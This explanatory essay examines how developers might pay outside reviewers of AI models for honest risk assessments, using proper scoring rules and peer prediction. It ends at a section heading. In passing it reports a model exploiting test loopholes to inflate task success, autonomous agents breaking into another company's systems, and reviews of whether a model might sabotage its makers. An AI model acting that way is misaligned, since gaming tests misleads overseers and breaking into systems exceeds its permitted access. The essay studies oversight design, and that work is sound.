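# Paying Outside Experts for Honest Assessments of AI Systems When the Developer Pays

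## What a developer buys from an outside reviewer

Developers of advanced AI systems often ask outside reviewers to examine a model before its release. Some reviewers test whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Others read the developer's own safety argument and judge whether it is sound. The field inconsistently calls this work third-party assessment, external evaluation or auditing. The developer usually chooses the reviewer and often pays, and a reviewer who hopes for more work has a reason to report less danger than the evidence supports. Economists and computer scientists have designed payment rules that reward honest reports the most, but it is unsettled whether any such rule could remove a hired reviewer's reason to flatter the developer.

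Legislators are already adopting this arrangement. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill before the US House of Representatives, would require the largest developers to retain licensed private organisations to audit their risk management. Connecticut has enacted a pilot in which a state department may approve up to five such organisations, whose certificates would help a company in court. In *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, the Institute for Law and AI notes that developers would typically select and pay their own certifiers under such schemes.

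OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes one form of the work. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI invited a panel of specialists to try their own biological scenarios on a version of the model that answers any request, including harmful ones. The specialists scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice. OpenAI used the scores in its deployment decisions and reported the exercise in the documents it published with each model.

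A virologist on such a panel might be paid a fixed fee to test a model that nobody outside the company has seen. After two weeks, she thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the model would get a determined novice past the step where novices usually fail. She found the work interesting, and the developer will have another model to test in a few months. Her fee for this review doesn't depend on how alarming or accurate her answer is, but she may suspect that the developer rehires the people who write "one in twenty".

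A reviewer's signal is what she has learned about the model. It is private because nobody else can inspect her beliefs. Her report is what she writes down, which may differ from her signal. A payment rule sets how much she receives for each possible report, given what else the payer knows by the time she is paid, such as later events or what other reviewers wrote. The rule is a truthful mechanism if a reviewer who cares only about the payment does best by reporting her signal accurately.

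When several reviewers report and each one's pay depends on all the reports, whether honesty "does best" can depend on what the other reviewers do. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) uses equilibrium as its standard, meaning that no participant expects to gain by changing strategy while the others keep to theirs. Truth-telling can meet that standard and still be a poor choice for a reviewer whose colleagues all lie. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) uses "dominantly truthful" for the stronger property that honesty maximises a participant's expected payment whatever the others do.

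*Blunt Honesty, Incentives, and Knowledge Exchange* (Knuteson, 2016) proposes a market in "bluntly honest" information with a simple payment rule. In Knuteson's usage, a friend who greets your silly business idea with sceptical support is honest, while a bluntly honest friend says the business has a 98% chance of closing within two years and will stake money on it. The buyer and seller are anonymous to each other and deal through a broker. The buyer pays $100 for an answer and the seller stakes $50 on it. If the answer proves right by an agreed date, the seller recovers the stake and earns another $50. If it proves wrong, the stake goes to charity, so that the buyer never profits from calling an answer wrong. The broker keeps $50 either way. A seller who thinks her answer has probability p of proving right expects to earn 50p − 50(1 − p), or 100p − 50 dollars, so she has a reason to sell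 only answers she thinks are more likely right than wrong.

Reviewers of AI systems now work very differently. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, commits to refusing any pay that depends on the outcome of its work. OpenAI likewise does not make payment depend on results. Such norms stop a developer from paying directly for a favourable report. Read literally, they would also forbid Knuteson's rule, under which pay depends on whether the answer was correct. A flat fee pays the same for an accurate report as for a flattering one, so the reviewer's choice between them depends on conscience and hopes of future work.

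### Private critique and public assessment

A developer may want a private critique, meaning a review for its own use. If a model has a flaw that will cause a scandal in six months, the developer would rather hear of it now, and a flattering reviewer wastes its money. The developer has a real interest in the truth here, but some of its staff have launch dates to meet and may not share that interest. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early. The manager who commissions a private critique may be under the same pressure.

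Users, investors, insurers and regulators also read public assessments. They need a reviewer because they cannot see the confidential material themselves, but they are not the ones paying. The developer gains from a favourable verdict whether or not it is true. Careful developers still have a reason to want strict reviewers. Brundage and colleagues argue that without credible audits, a careless company can make the same safety claims as a careful one while spending less. But a careless company is best served by a reviewer who only looks strict, since it also wants an assessment that readers will believe.

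The two kinds are harder to tell apart when a private report later becomes public. In 2025 OpenAI prepared to release gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download and retrain. To estimate the worst case, OpenAI retrained the model for harmful uses and asked outsiders to criticise the method, including METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. According to METR (2025), OpenAI limited the scope to recommendations that bore on catastrophic risk, concerned additional tests or better ways of drawing out dangerous abilities, and were feasible within 14 business days. METR sent 17 recommendations, six marked high-urgency, to OpenAI's researchers and its internal safety advisory group. At this stage the critique was private, and OpenAI changed its experiments in response.

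OpenAI wrote in the document accompanying the model that it had incorporated 9 of METR's 17 recommendations. The researchers had meant the list as a set of fixes, but a member of the public would read "9 of 17" as a sign that independent experts had scrutinised the release. METR had assessed neither the model's overall capabilities nor whether it should be released. METR counted eight recommendations as incorporated, leaving out one it considered only partly addressed. That one asked for clear criteria for classing a model as highly capable in a dangerous field, and OpenAI replied that it had internal thresholds but did not share them. Readers could learn all this because METR published its own account in October 2025, under an agreement that required OpenAI's approval. METR removed one reference to a confidential draft at OpenAI's request, and it says its conclusions did not change.

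Whether a report is a private critique or a public credential depends on how the reviewer expects it to be used when she writes it, not on its wording. If she expects the developer to count and quote her recommendations, both she and the developer choosing a reviewer will have the public in mind. To preserve the incentives of a private critique, the developer has to commit beforehand to not using it as a credential.

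Many engagements mix the two by design. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR wrote a private report for each of four companies, the companies approved which confidential facts it could disclose, and METR then wrote a public report that they had no right to veto. Buck, a writer on the forum LessWrong who works on AI risk, uses the term "evidence-laundering", not meant as an insult, for the general practice of turning private evidence into a public conclusion without showing readers the facts that support it. The practice protects trade secrets, but readers have to rely mostly on the reviewer's honesty.

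### Producing evidence and judging it

The virologist on the panel produces evidence. Other reviewers run no tests and judge the evidence a developer already has. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) uses "evaluation" for a particular test and "assessment" for a judgement about whether evidence supports a claim. Other sources use these terms more loosely. Buck calls the two kinds of work "fact generation" and "evidence analysis", and thinks they require such different skills that it is odd how often writers on auditing lump them together.

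METR judges the arguments in Anthropic's risk reports. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or its makers. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's own misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It also found several steps of the argument weak, and said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A second review, in May, covered the risk that a model might automate research and development. METR (2026) again accepted Anthropic's conclusion, but only because of evidence from outside the report, including METR's own tests, and it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone.

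A reviewer of this kind judges both the conclusion and the argument for it, and the two judgments can differ. That complicates any payment rule. A rule that paid METR for being right about the risk would have paid it the same amount whether or not it noticed the gap in the argument, and that gap may be what the developer most needs to hear about before the next model.

*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists three functions that outside work serves for a developer. Confirmation checks the developer's own assessment. Robustness work tests the same safety claims with methods the developer did not use. Supplementation provides expertise or staff the developer lacks. A reviewer can confirm a result either by running the test again or by examining its design, so these functions do not correspond to the division between producing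 and judging.

| Function | What the reviewer does | Kind of work | Limits the Forum notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | Reruns the developer's tests | Producing | Costly; models vary from run to run |
| Confirmation | Examines whether the tests measure what they should | Judging | Misses errors in how staff ran the tests |
| Confirmation | Follows the reasoning from results to safety conclusion | Judging | Sees the intended design more than the working system |
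| Robustness | Applies its own tests | Producing | Quality varies; few people have the skills |
| Robustness | Attacks the safeguards | Producing | Depends on the tester's skill and ingenuity |
| Supplementation | Designs specialised tests for internal use | Producing | Needs close integration with the developer's team |

Supplementation is close to pure private critique. The other two functions can serve either audience.

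### The case for a market in honest reviews

Suppose someone proposes to fix the incentive problem by paying reviewers under a truthful mechanism. The best argument for the proposal has four premises:

1. Reviewers have the access and skill to learn something worth knowing about the system.
2. Some payment rule makes an honest report pay best.
3. The reward for honesty under that rule outweighs whatever the reviewer could gain elsewhere by flattery.
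4. The developer cannot undo the rule through its choice of reviewers or its control over publication.

A better payment formula doesn't help if the reviewer saw too little, and even a well-informed, well-paid reviewer doesn't help the public if the developer can withhold the report.

Outside reviewers often get little access. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated auditors with different levels of access to a model's internals, numbers of queries and amounts of computing capacity. Queries and computing capacity mattered more than access to the internals for measuring how differently a model treats two groups. But access to the internals was decisive for catching a developer that passes off the model's answer to one input as its answer to another. What a reviewer can learn therefore depends on the task as well as on how much access the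 developer grants. Goyal and colleagues cite an example of tight limits from the sole outside investigation after autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance, and they could not query the main model involved.

A reviewer's skill matters as much as its honesty, because an honest reviewer can still report a wrong number. OpenAI reports that when METR tested GPT-5.4, the model at first seemed able to complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from exploiting loopholes in the tests, and excluding those lowered the figure to about 6 hours. An honest reviewer can also understate the danger by giving a model too small a budget. When the UK AI Security Institute raised a model's budget tenfold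 in a simulated cyberattack, its performance improved by up to 59%.

How a payment rule can encourage honesty depends on whether anyone will ever learn the truth. *An Information Theoretic Framework* notes that if the payer can check a report later, the prospect of that check can motivate honesty. Otherwise, the rule has to work from the reports themselves. The virologist faces both kinds of question. Another laboratory can check within weeks whether the model corrects a faulty protocol. But everyone hopes never to find out whether the model would help a terrorist cause a pandemic, so payment for that assessment has to depend on the reports themselves.

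Even a sound payment rule controls only the payments made under it. *Buying Private Data without Verification* (2014) observes that research on eliciting information has generally assumed participants who care only about the payment, not about how anyone uses what they report. A reviewer who wants another contract cares about both. Knuteson concedes that his scheme reduces such outside incentives without eliminating them, and by his own numbers a small one may be enough to make dishonesty worthwhile. Suppose the virologist is 80% sure that another laboratory will confirm a dangerous ability. Answering "yes" earns her $30 on average and answering "no" loses her $30, so honesty is worth $60. If "no" improves her prospects of future work by more than that, she does better to say "no". Multiplying the stakes by a thousand makes honesty worth $60,000, but then she must be able to lose $50,000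 on a wrong answer.

A reviewer may have something other than a fee to gain from pleasing the developer. Tech Policy Press describes many assessor organisations as small and vulnerable to financial dependence on the companies they evaluate, and reviewers can come to depend on access in much the same way. METR acknowledges that its need for good working relationships with developers affected some judgement calls in its 2026 risk report. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its core assessment. No payment for accuracy offset the pressure to maintain those relationships. METR stands by its conclusions, and its candour is unusual.

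A developer that controls the review process can defeat the purpose of outside review even if every reviewer is honest. Suppose ten honest experts estimate some danger at between 2% and 30%. If the developer knows which three worry least, it can hire only them. If it doesn't, it can hire all ten and publish only the three lowest estimates. Either way, the published reports are sincere but together give a false picture of the experts' views. Brundage and colleagues find that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that draw on confidential information, and they call for standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors.

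The last two premises are easier to satisfy for private critique, because a developer that wants the truth has little reason to reward flattery or hide the answer from itself. A payment scheme might therefore work for private critique but fail for public assessment, even with the same reviewers and formula.

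## Paying for predictions that can be checked

A payment rule is easiest to design when the reviewer's predictions can be checked against later events. Meteorologists studied this case early, since they soon learn whether it rained. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that grading schemes could lead forecasters to predict something other than what they expected. It was often easier to work out how a forecast would affect the grade than to predict the weather, so a forecaster might resort to "hedging" or "playing the system".

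Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, proposed a score without this flaw for forecasts stated as probabilities. The grader assigns 1 to the outcome that occurred and 0 to the others, squares the gap between each of these numbers and the probability stated for that outcome, and adds up the squares. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast that was certain of the wrong outcome scores 2. In Brier's example, it rained on three of ten occasions. A forecaster who cannot tell the occasions apart does best by giving rain a 30% chance every time, for an average score of 0.42. The forecasts in the example did distinguish between occasions and averaged 0.19.

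### The quadratic rule

A developer can turn Brier's score into a fee. Suppose the question is whether an outside team will find a jailbreak, meaning a prompt that gets the model past its safeguards, within 90 days. The reviewer reports a probability r. After 90 days, x is 1 if the team has found a jailbreak and 0 if it hasn't, and the developer pays

pay = k[1 − (x − r)²]

where k is the most she can earn. If she believes the probability is p, her expected pay is

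k[1 − p(1 − r)² − (1 − p)r²]

= k[1 − p(1 − p)] − k(r − p)²

Her report r appears only in the last term, which is zero when r equals p and costs her money otherwise.

With k = $10,000 and a believed risk of 30%, an honest report earns her $7,900 on average, and reporting 10% earns her $7,500. Her shading is the gap between the risk she believes in and the lower risk she reports. Here, a shading of 20 percentage points costs her $400, about 5% of her fee. She expects the team to find nothing seven times in ten, and in those cases the flattering report pays more than the honest one, $9,900 compared with $9,100. It loses on average only because in the other three cases it pays $1,900 and the honest report pays $5,100. The cost grows with the square of the shading, so a shading of 5 points costs her only $25.

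The quadratic rule is one of infinitely many with this property. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if no other report has a higher expected score than the forecaster's honest forecast, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower one. They also prove a rigorous version of a result by the statistician Leonard Savage (1971) that describes all such rules.

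Savage's result is easiest to see on a graph. The horizontal axis shows the reviewer's belief, and the height of a curve shows her expected pay for reporting it honestly. Under a strictly proper rule, this curve bends upwards everywhere. Each report she might make has a tangent, the straight line that touches the curve at that point, and the tangent's height at her true belief is her expected pay for that report. A curve that bends upwards lies above each of its tangents except where they touch, so a dishonest report always earns less on average than an honest one. How much less depends on how sharply the curve bends, which is the same everywhere for the quadratic rule.

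### Rare disasters

At a believed risk of 1%, reporting zero costs the reviewer $1. In theory, that is enough to keep the report honest. Sono (2006), in *個人的確率の抽出に関する1971年のサヴェジ氏の論文の第10節について*, quotes from the practical notes at the end of Savage's paper, where Savage observes that an ideal respondent gives the same answer under every proper rule, even for extremely small payments. The choice of rule matters because real reviewers aren't ideal and might give up $1 to avoid an awkward meeting.

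The logarithmic rule penalizes misreporting small probabilities more heavily than the quadratic rule does. It pays a fixed sum plus b times the natural logarithm of the probability that the reviewer gave to what actually happened. A reviewer who called an event impossible faces an unlimited loss if it occurs. With b = $2,600, a reviewer who believes 30% but reports 10% loses about $400 in expected pay, the same as under the quadratic rule. Reporting 0.1% instead of 1% loses the reviewer $37, compared with 81 cents under the quadratic rule.

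Nobody can collect an unlimited loss, so Savage suggested forbidding reports below some floor, such as 0.1%. Even then, if the fixed sum is $10,000, a reviewer who reported 0.1% would owe the developer nearly $8,000 if the event occurred. If the developer writes off such debts, the rule no longer ensures that honesty pays best. Every report below about 2% pays nothing if the event occurs, while lower reports still pay more if it doesn't. Anyone who puts the risk below 5% therefore expects to earn the most by reporting the lowest figure allowed.

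The developer can instead reduce b until no payment falls below zero. This keeps the rule truthful but almost halves the cost of flattery.

| Rule | Cost of shading from 30% to 10% | Cost of shading from 1% to 0.1% | Lowest possible payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, k = $10,000 | $400 | $0.81 | $0 |
| Logarithmic, b = $2,600, no report below 0.1% | $400 | $37 | Reviewer owes $7,960 |
| Logarithmic, b = $1,447, no report below 0.1% | $222 | $20 | About $0 |

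A better formula would not help much. Under any proper rule, reporting a lower risk never reduces the pay if the disaster doesn't happen. A reviewer can therefore earn more by reporting honestly than by reporting zero only if the disaster happens, and if she believes the risk is one in a million, she expects to collect that extra money one time in a million. If all payments lie between nothing and $10,000, honesty raises her expected pay by at most one cent. To raise it by $400, the developer would have to put $400 million at stake. Savage expected "insuperable difficulties" for any serious cash incentive to reveal such probabilities.

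The payer can sometimes turn a small probability into a larger number by asking about many cases at once. Savage thought it impractical to bet with him on whether one newly married couple would have quadruplets, but he could estimate how many sets would arrive in the next million American births (about two). A reviewer could likewise forecast how many of a model's next million conversations will contain some rare failure. But Savage thought the benefit was "largely illusory" for a real expert, who would want to consider details such as the mother being very young and herself a twin, because nobody can collect a million cases that share those details. Finding similar cases would be at least as hard for the first catastrophe caused by a new kind of model.

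### Which claims about an AI system can become forecasts

Before the reviewer makes a forecast, she and the developer have to agree on an event, a deadline and a way to determine whether the event happened in time. Some claims in a safety review can meet these conditions, though usually only in a narrower form.

| Claim in the review | Forecast that events could settle | What the forecast leaves out |
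|---|---|---|
| The safeguards are hard to get past | Chance that an outside team finds a jailbreak within 90 days | Attackers with more time or skill |
| The model can't yet do a certain kind of work | Its score on a named test that another laboratory will run in six months | Abilities that the test misses |
| The developer's measurements are reliable | Chance that a second laboratory gets a result within a stated margin | Errors common to both laboratories |
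| The model rarely misbehaves in use | Number of logged failures per million conversations | Failures that nobody notices |
| The model would not help someone cause a pandemic | None that anyone would want to settle | Everything |
| The safety argument is sound | None, since a bad argument can have a true conclusion | Everything |

The wording of a forecast can matter as much as the reviewer's honesty. If the contract hadn't specified whether successes through loopholes would count, two reviewers with identical beliefs about GPT-5.4 could have given different forecasts, one matching METR's figure of 13 hours and the other its figure of 6. The developer may also be able to influence the outcome. If it chooses the outside team and sets the team's budget, it can make the team less likely to find a jailbreak within 90 days without making the model any safer.

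A reviewer who is paid for checkable forecasts may also neglect the rest of the job. Savage advised payers to give the largest rewards for work on the questions they most want answered, if necessary through separate large and small contracts. That doesn't help when nobody can settle the most important question.

Scored forecasts might still provide indirect evidence about those questions. A single outcome is little evidence of a forecaster's bias, but a long series shows whether she habitually overstates or understates probabilities. Brier compared 85 rain forecasts with the weather that followed and found that when forecasters had given rain a chance of 80% or more, it rained only half the time. A reviewer's record on jailbreaks and test scores would likewise give readers some reason to trust or distrust her forecasts about pandemics. The inference is weak, though, because she may be honest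 where she expects to be checked and flatter the developer where she doesn't. Savage also warned that if an expert suspects a client of correcting for her known optimism or pessimism, the two may be on "the escalator to perdition", with each adjusting to the other.

### Paying for effort as well as honesty

A reviewer can honestly report a belief that she did no work to form. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) notes that all proper scoring rules encourage an expert to report her belief accurately, but some encourage her more strongly than others to gather evidence first.

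Suppose that before starting work the reviewer puts the chance of a jailbreak at 30%. Two weeks of testing would move her estimate to either 10% or 50%, and she considers the two equally likely. Under the quadratic rule with k = $10,000, she expects $7,900 if she skips the testing and reports 30%. If she does the testing, she expects $9,100 if her estimate falls to 10% and $7,500 if it rises to 50%, or $8,300 on average. The two weeks of testing would therefore raise her expected pay by $400.

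Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, survey attempts to find the rule that maximizes this reward while keeping payments within fixed limits. When the payer knows what beliefs the research could lead to, the best rule for a reviewer who cares only about average pay is V-shaped, meaning that the curve of expected pay has a single sharp bend at her starting belief. In this example, the rule gives her a choice between two bets. If she says the chance is above 30%, she earns $10,000 if the team finds a jailbreak. If she says it is below 30%, she earns $4,286 if the team finds none. A losing bet pays nothing. Without testing, she expects to earn $3,000 from either bet. With testing, she expects about $4,430, so the two weeks' work now adds about $1,430 to her expected pay.

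The drawback is that the rule pays only for being on the correct side of 30%, so a reviewer who believes 29% can report 1% and lose nothing. The developer therefore has to decide whether it worries more about laziness or about shading. It also has to know the reviewer's starting belief. If it only partly knows what she could learn, there is a stronger case for the older rules. *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge* (2021) shows that the quadratic and logarithmic rules are each best at encouraging research under different conditions.

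A review usually covers several questions. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (2020) finds that averaging separate scores for them is far from the best way to encourage effort. Paying only for the question on which the reviewer expects to score highest, given her findings, works much better. The payer may also not know the reviewer's costs. In *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems*, Oesterheld and Conitzer derive the payment scheme that minimises the payer's worst-case regret when it never learns those costs.

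Raising the stakes would also encourage effort, but Savage noted that bigger swings in pay give the expert more reason to distort her report to reduce her risk. He hoped that small or even symbolic scored payments, on top of an ordinary fee, would be enough. The ordinary fee doesn't affect her incentive to be honest, because it is the same whatever she reports. This arrangement seems more practical for AI reviews, because the developer can pay an ordinary fee for two weeks of testing and check the logs to see whether the reviewer did the work.

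### A warning that prevents its own test

If a reviewer warns that a model is dangerous and the developer withholds it, nobody may ever learn whether she was right. In a passage that Sono quotes, Savage describes a geologist who advises a company on whether to drill an oil well. If he advises against drilling and the company listens, his forecast is never tested. Savage thought this problem was everywhere, since we never learn what would have happened if a surgeon had operated on a patient he chose not to, or if a college had admitted a student it rejected.

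A developer that applies the quadratic rule only to the forecasts it can check gives the reviewer a reason to steer its decisions. Suppose it has two possible safeguards and will use whichever she rates as less likely to fail. She believes that A has a 30% chance of failing and B a 90% chance. If she reports this, the developer uses A and her expected payment is $7,900. If she instead reports 95% for A and 90% for B, the developer uses B. Her expected payment is then $9,100, because B's outcome is easier to predict and her false forecast for A is never checked. She therefore expects to earn $1,200 more by getting the developer to use the worse safeguard.

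*General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) describes a model of this problem in which the decision maker announces beforehand how the expert's forecasts will determine the probability of each action. If every action has some chance of being chosen, the decision maker can restore the incentive to be honest by dividing the score for the chosen action by its probability. Suppose the developer uses the safeguard the expert rates as better 95% of the time and the other one 5% of the time. When it uses the lower-rated safeguard, it multiplies her score by 20. On average both forecasts then count equally, and she does best by being honest about both. But a single payment could reach $200,000, and the developer has to use the safeguard that looks worse one time in twenty.

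Randomising releases in this way would mean releasing some models that a reviewer had called dangerous, which no sensible developer or regulator would accept. The developer could instead pick a small share of withheld models at random, have an outside team attack them in a sealed environment, and scale up the reviewers' payments to make up for the small share tested. This would settle whether a jailbreak existed, but not what the public would have done with it.

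There is a cheaper solution if the developer commits to a threshold. Suppose it will withhold the model whenever the reported risk is above 20%. If it pays nothing for a forecast that blocks the release, a reviewer who cares only about pay will never submit one. It could instead pay a flat $8,400 for such a forecast, which is what someone who believes the risk is exactly 20% expects to earn from an honest scored forecast. A reviewer who believes the risk is 30% then does best to block the release, and would expect to earn $600 less by reporting 20% to let it through. A reviewer who believes the risk is 10% still does best to report 10% and be paid by the score. However, every report above the threshold pays the same, so the reviewer has no financial reason to distinguish a 25% risk from a 90% one.

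Other proposals change what the payer asks for. *Eliciting predictions and recommendations for decision making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) studies recommendations as well as predictions about each option. *Decision Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld and Conitzer) studies an expert who recommends one action and predicts only that action's outcome. The payer follows the recommendation, so it will observe the outcome.

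Savage suggested giving the geologist a small share of the company's profits and losses, so that he gains from good decisions whether or not anyone tests his forecasts. That might suit a private critique, in which the developer wants advice that serves its own interests. It would be a bad way to pay for a public assessment, because the reviewer would share the profits from a release while much of the harm fell on other people. Even for the geologist, Savage worried that the wish to "appear worthy" of retention and promotion might conflict with honesty. He thought this problem affected every use of proper scoring rules with professional experts. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) designs rules for experts who stand to gain from the decision itself.

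### What people do when they see the incentives

The calculations so far assume that the reviewer cares only about her average pay, but many people also dislike risk. Liu and Saona give the example of an analyst who believes a project has a 75% chance of success, under a quadratic rule that pays at most 100. An honest report pays 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, for an average of 81.25. Reporting 50% pays 75 either way, and a sufficiently cautious analyst will prefer that. Cautious reviewers therefore shift their reports towards 50%. A reviewer who puts a danger at 30% would exaggerate it, so dislike of risk works against flattery when the believed risk is below one half.

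The binarised scoring rule is meant to remove this distortion by using the quadratic formula to set the chance of winning a fixed prize. Anyone who wants the best chance of winning should then report honestly, however cautious they are. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether people do so in practice.

The experimenters recruited undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh, about 60 for each version of the main experiment. In each of ten rounds, they told participants the chance of red, such as 8 in 10, and then selected a red or a blue urn at random. Participants first stated the chance that the selected urn was red. The experimenters therefore knew the honest answer, which is rarely possible with real beliefs. Every participant read that the most accurate guess would give the best chance of winning an $8 prize.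 One group also saw exactly how each possible answer would change the chance of winning if the urn was red and if it was blue.

The group that saw these numbers gave false answers 41.5% of the time, against 21.7% for the group that didn't. When the true chance was something other than 50%, the rates were 52.8% and 20.3%. False answers from the group that saw the numbers tended to move towards 50%, which the numbers help explain. A participant who knew the chance of red was 80% but reported 70% lowered her overall chance of winning by only one percentage point, and raised her chance of winning if the urn was blue from 36% to 51%. Some participants said afterwards that they stayed at 50% because it gave them a 75% chance of the prize either way.

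Danz and colleagues ran further versions to rule out other explanations. A calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning reduced false answers to 32.5%. In a group that started without the numbers and learned about them from feedback after each round, false answers rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34% in the last two. A short verbal description of how the prize draw worked, with no table of chances, did little harm, and 24.5% of answers were false. Participants' attitudes to risk did not predict who answered falsely. An online version using the quadratic rule showed the same pattern, with 39.2% false answers when participants saw the incentives and 25.6% when they did not. A later review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024), concludes that the most popular methods of eliciting beliefs discourage truthful reports.

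How far this applies to professional reviewers is uncertain. The students were playing for $8, and nobody stood to gain from a flattering answer. A reviewer with a $10,000 contract has more reason to study the rule, and Savage expected that someone who understood why a rule was proper would largely ignore its details. But the students' small lies cost them little for the same reason that the reviewer's lie costs only $400, which is that the quadratic formula barely penalises reports close to the truth. Even a weak competing motive can outweigh so small a penalty, and a reviewer who hopes for another contract has a stronger one.

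One response is to tell reviewers only that honesty pays best. Only one of the 60 students who did not see the numbers asked for the details afterwards. But Danz and colleagues are uncomfortable with a method that works by keeping people ignorant of their incentives, and a professional probably wouldn't sign a contract without seeing how it determines her pay.

They also suggest asking less precise questions with stronger incentives, such as whether a probability is above a cutoff that matters for the decision. With a cutoff of 20%, the developer could pay the reviewer $10,000 if she says "above" and the team finds a jailbreak, or $2,500 if she says "below" and it finds none. If she believes the probability is 30%, she expects $3,000 from honestly saying "above" and $1,750 from flattering the developer with "below", so flattery costs her $1,250 instead of $400. If she believes it is 21%,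 flattery costs her only $125. She therefore still loses the least money by flattering the developer in close cases, where a small change in her answer can decide whether the developer releases the model.

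## Paying for judgements that cannot be checked

When no later event will settle a question, a payer can still compare what different reviewers say about it. Peer prediction is a family of payment rules based on such comparisons. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) proposed it for product ratings, academic reviewing and similar work, where the truth may not exist, may stay private or may emerge too late to base payment on. The paper also mentions outcomes that depend on the report itself. An admissions committee member who vetoes a candidate will never be proved wrong about her, much like a reviewer whose warning blocks a release.

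### Scoring one reviewer against another

Suppose the virologist and a colleague separately examine the same safeguard. Both know that 30% of such safeguards have a serious flaw. If there is a flaw, each of them finds it with probability 0.8, and if there isn't, each raises a false alarm with probability 0.1. They can't compare notes, and each reports either "flaw" or "no flaw".

The simplest scheme pays the two experts when their answers match. If both are honest, they both report a flaw 19.9% of the time and both report none 57.9% of the time, for a total match rate of 77.8%. If the virologist finds a flaw, she thinks there is a 64% chance that her colleague has reported one too, so reporting the flaw gives her the best chance of a match.

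This stops working when flaws are rarer. If only 5% of safeguards have a flaw, a reviewer who finds one should suspect a false alarm, and she expects an honest colleague to report "no flaw" 69% of the time. Her best chance of matching him is to report "no flaw" too. Miller and colleagues describe the same problem on eBay, where a buyer who has a bad experience with a highly rated seller still expects the next buyer to be satisfied.

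Their solution is to pay the virologist for how well her report predicts her colleague's. From the known rates, the payer calculates that her colleague has a 64% chance of reporting a flaw if she found one and a 16% chance if she didn't. The payer therefore treats a report of "flaw" from her as a 64% forecast that he will report a flaw, and a report of "no flaw" as a 16% forecast. It then scores the forecast against his report with a proper scoring rule, which pays most on average for an honest forecast. She doesn't have to do the arithmetic herself, but she has to trust the payer to do it correctly and her colleague to be honest.

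Under the quadratic rule with a maximum of $10,000, her pay is:

| | Colleague reports "flaw" | Colleague reports "no flaw" |
|---|---|---|
| She reports "flaw" | $8,718 | $5,879 |
| She reports "no flaw" | $2,959 | $9,741 |

If she has found a flaw, she expects $7,701 from reporting it and $5,387 from hiding it. If she has found none, she expects $8,650 from saying so and $6,336 from inventing one. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, and in either case she expects to earn $2,314 more from it than from lying. When only 5% of safeguards are flawed, honesty is still an equilibrium as long as the payer recalculates the forecasts, but the difference falls to about $400. Miller and colleagues show that the payer can multiply all the payments to cover the cost of careful work without weakening the incentive to be honest.

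The payer needs to know the rates. Suppose it assumes that 30% of safeguards are flawed, but both reviewers believe the figure is 5%. A virologist who finds a flaw then thinks there is a 31% chance that her colleague will report one. That is closer to the 16% forecast than to the 64% one, so she expects to earn about $900 more by hiding the flaw. For a new kind of model, nobody has past records to estimate these rates from.

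### When everyone says "no flaw"

Honesty is one equilibrium, but the virologist and her colleague can reach another by both saying "no flaw" whatever they find. Each then earns $9,741 every time, compared with an average of $8,356 if both are honest. Neither gains by changing alone, because a reviewer who reports a flaw while the other doesn't earns only $5,879. The simple matching scheme has the same problem, since two reviewers who always say "no flaw" always match.

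This is an uninformative equilibrium, in which nobody's report depends on what they saw. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) explain in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* why every peer-prediction scheme has such equilibria. If nobody else's report reflects the truth, paying a person based on those reports can't give them a reason to report truthfully.

Two reviewers who always say "flaw" would also earn more than honest ones, at $8,718 each. In many uses of peer prediction, it is unclear which of these empty answers people would settle on, and that uncertainty protects the scheme a little. But reviewers hired by a developer know which answer the client would like, and each can guess that the other knows it too, so they can reach the flattering equilibrium without discussing it.

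One response is to redesign the payments so that honest reviewers earn the most. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) shows how to do this for questions with two possible answers. Choosing the scoring rule carefully and slightly modifying the scheme can generally make the honest equilibrium pay more than any other, but the payer still needs to know the rates.

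### Subtracting agreement on different tasks

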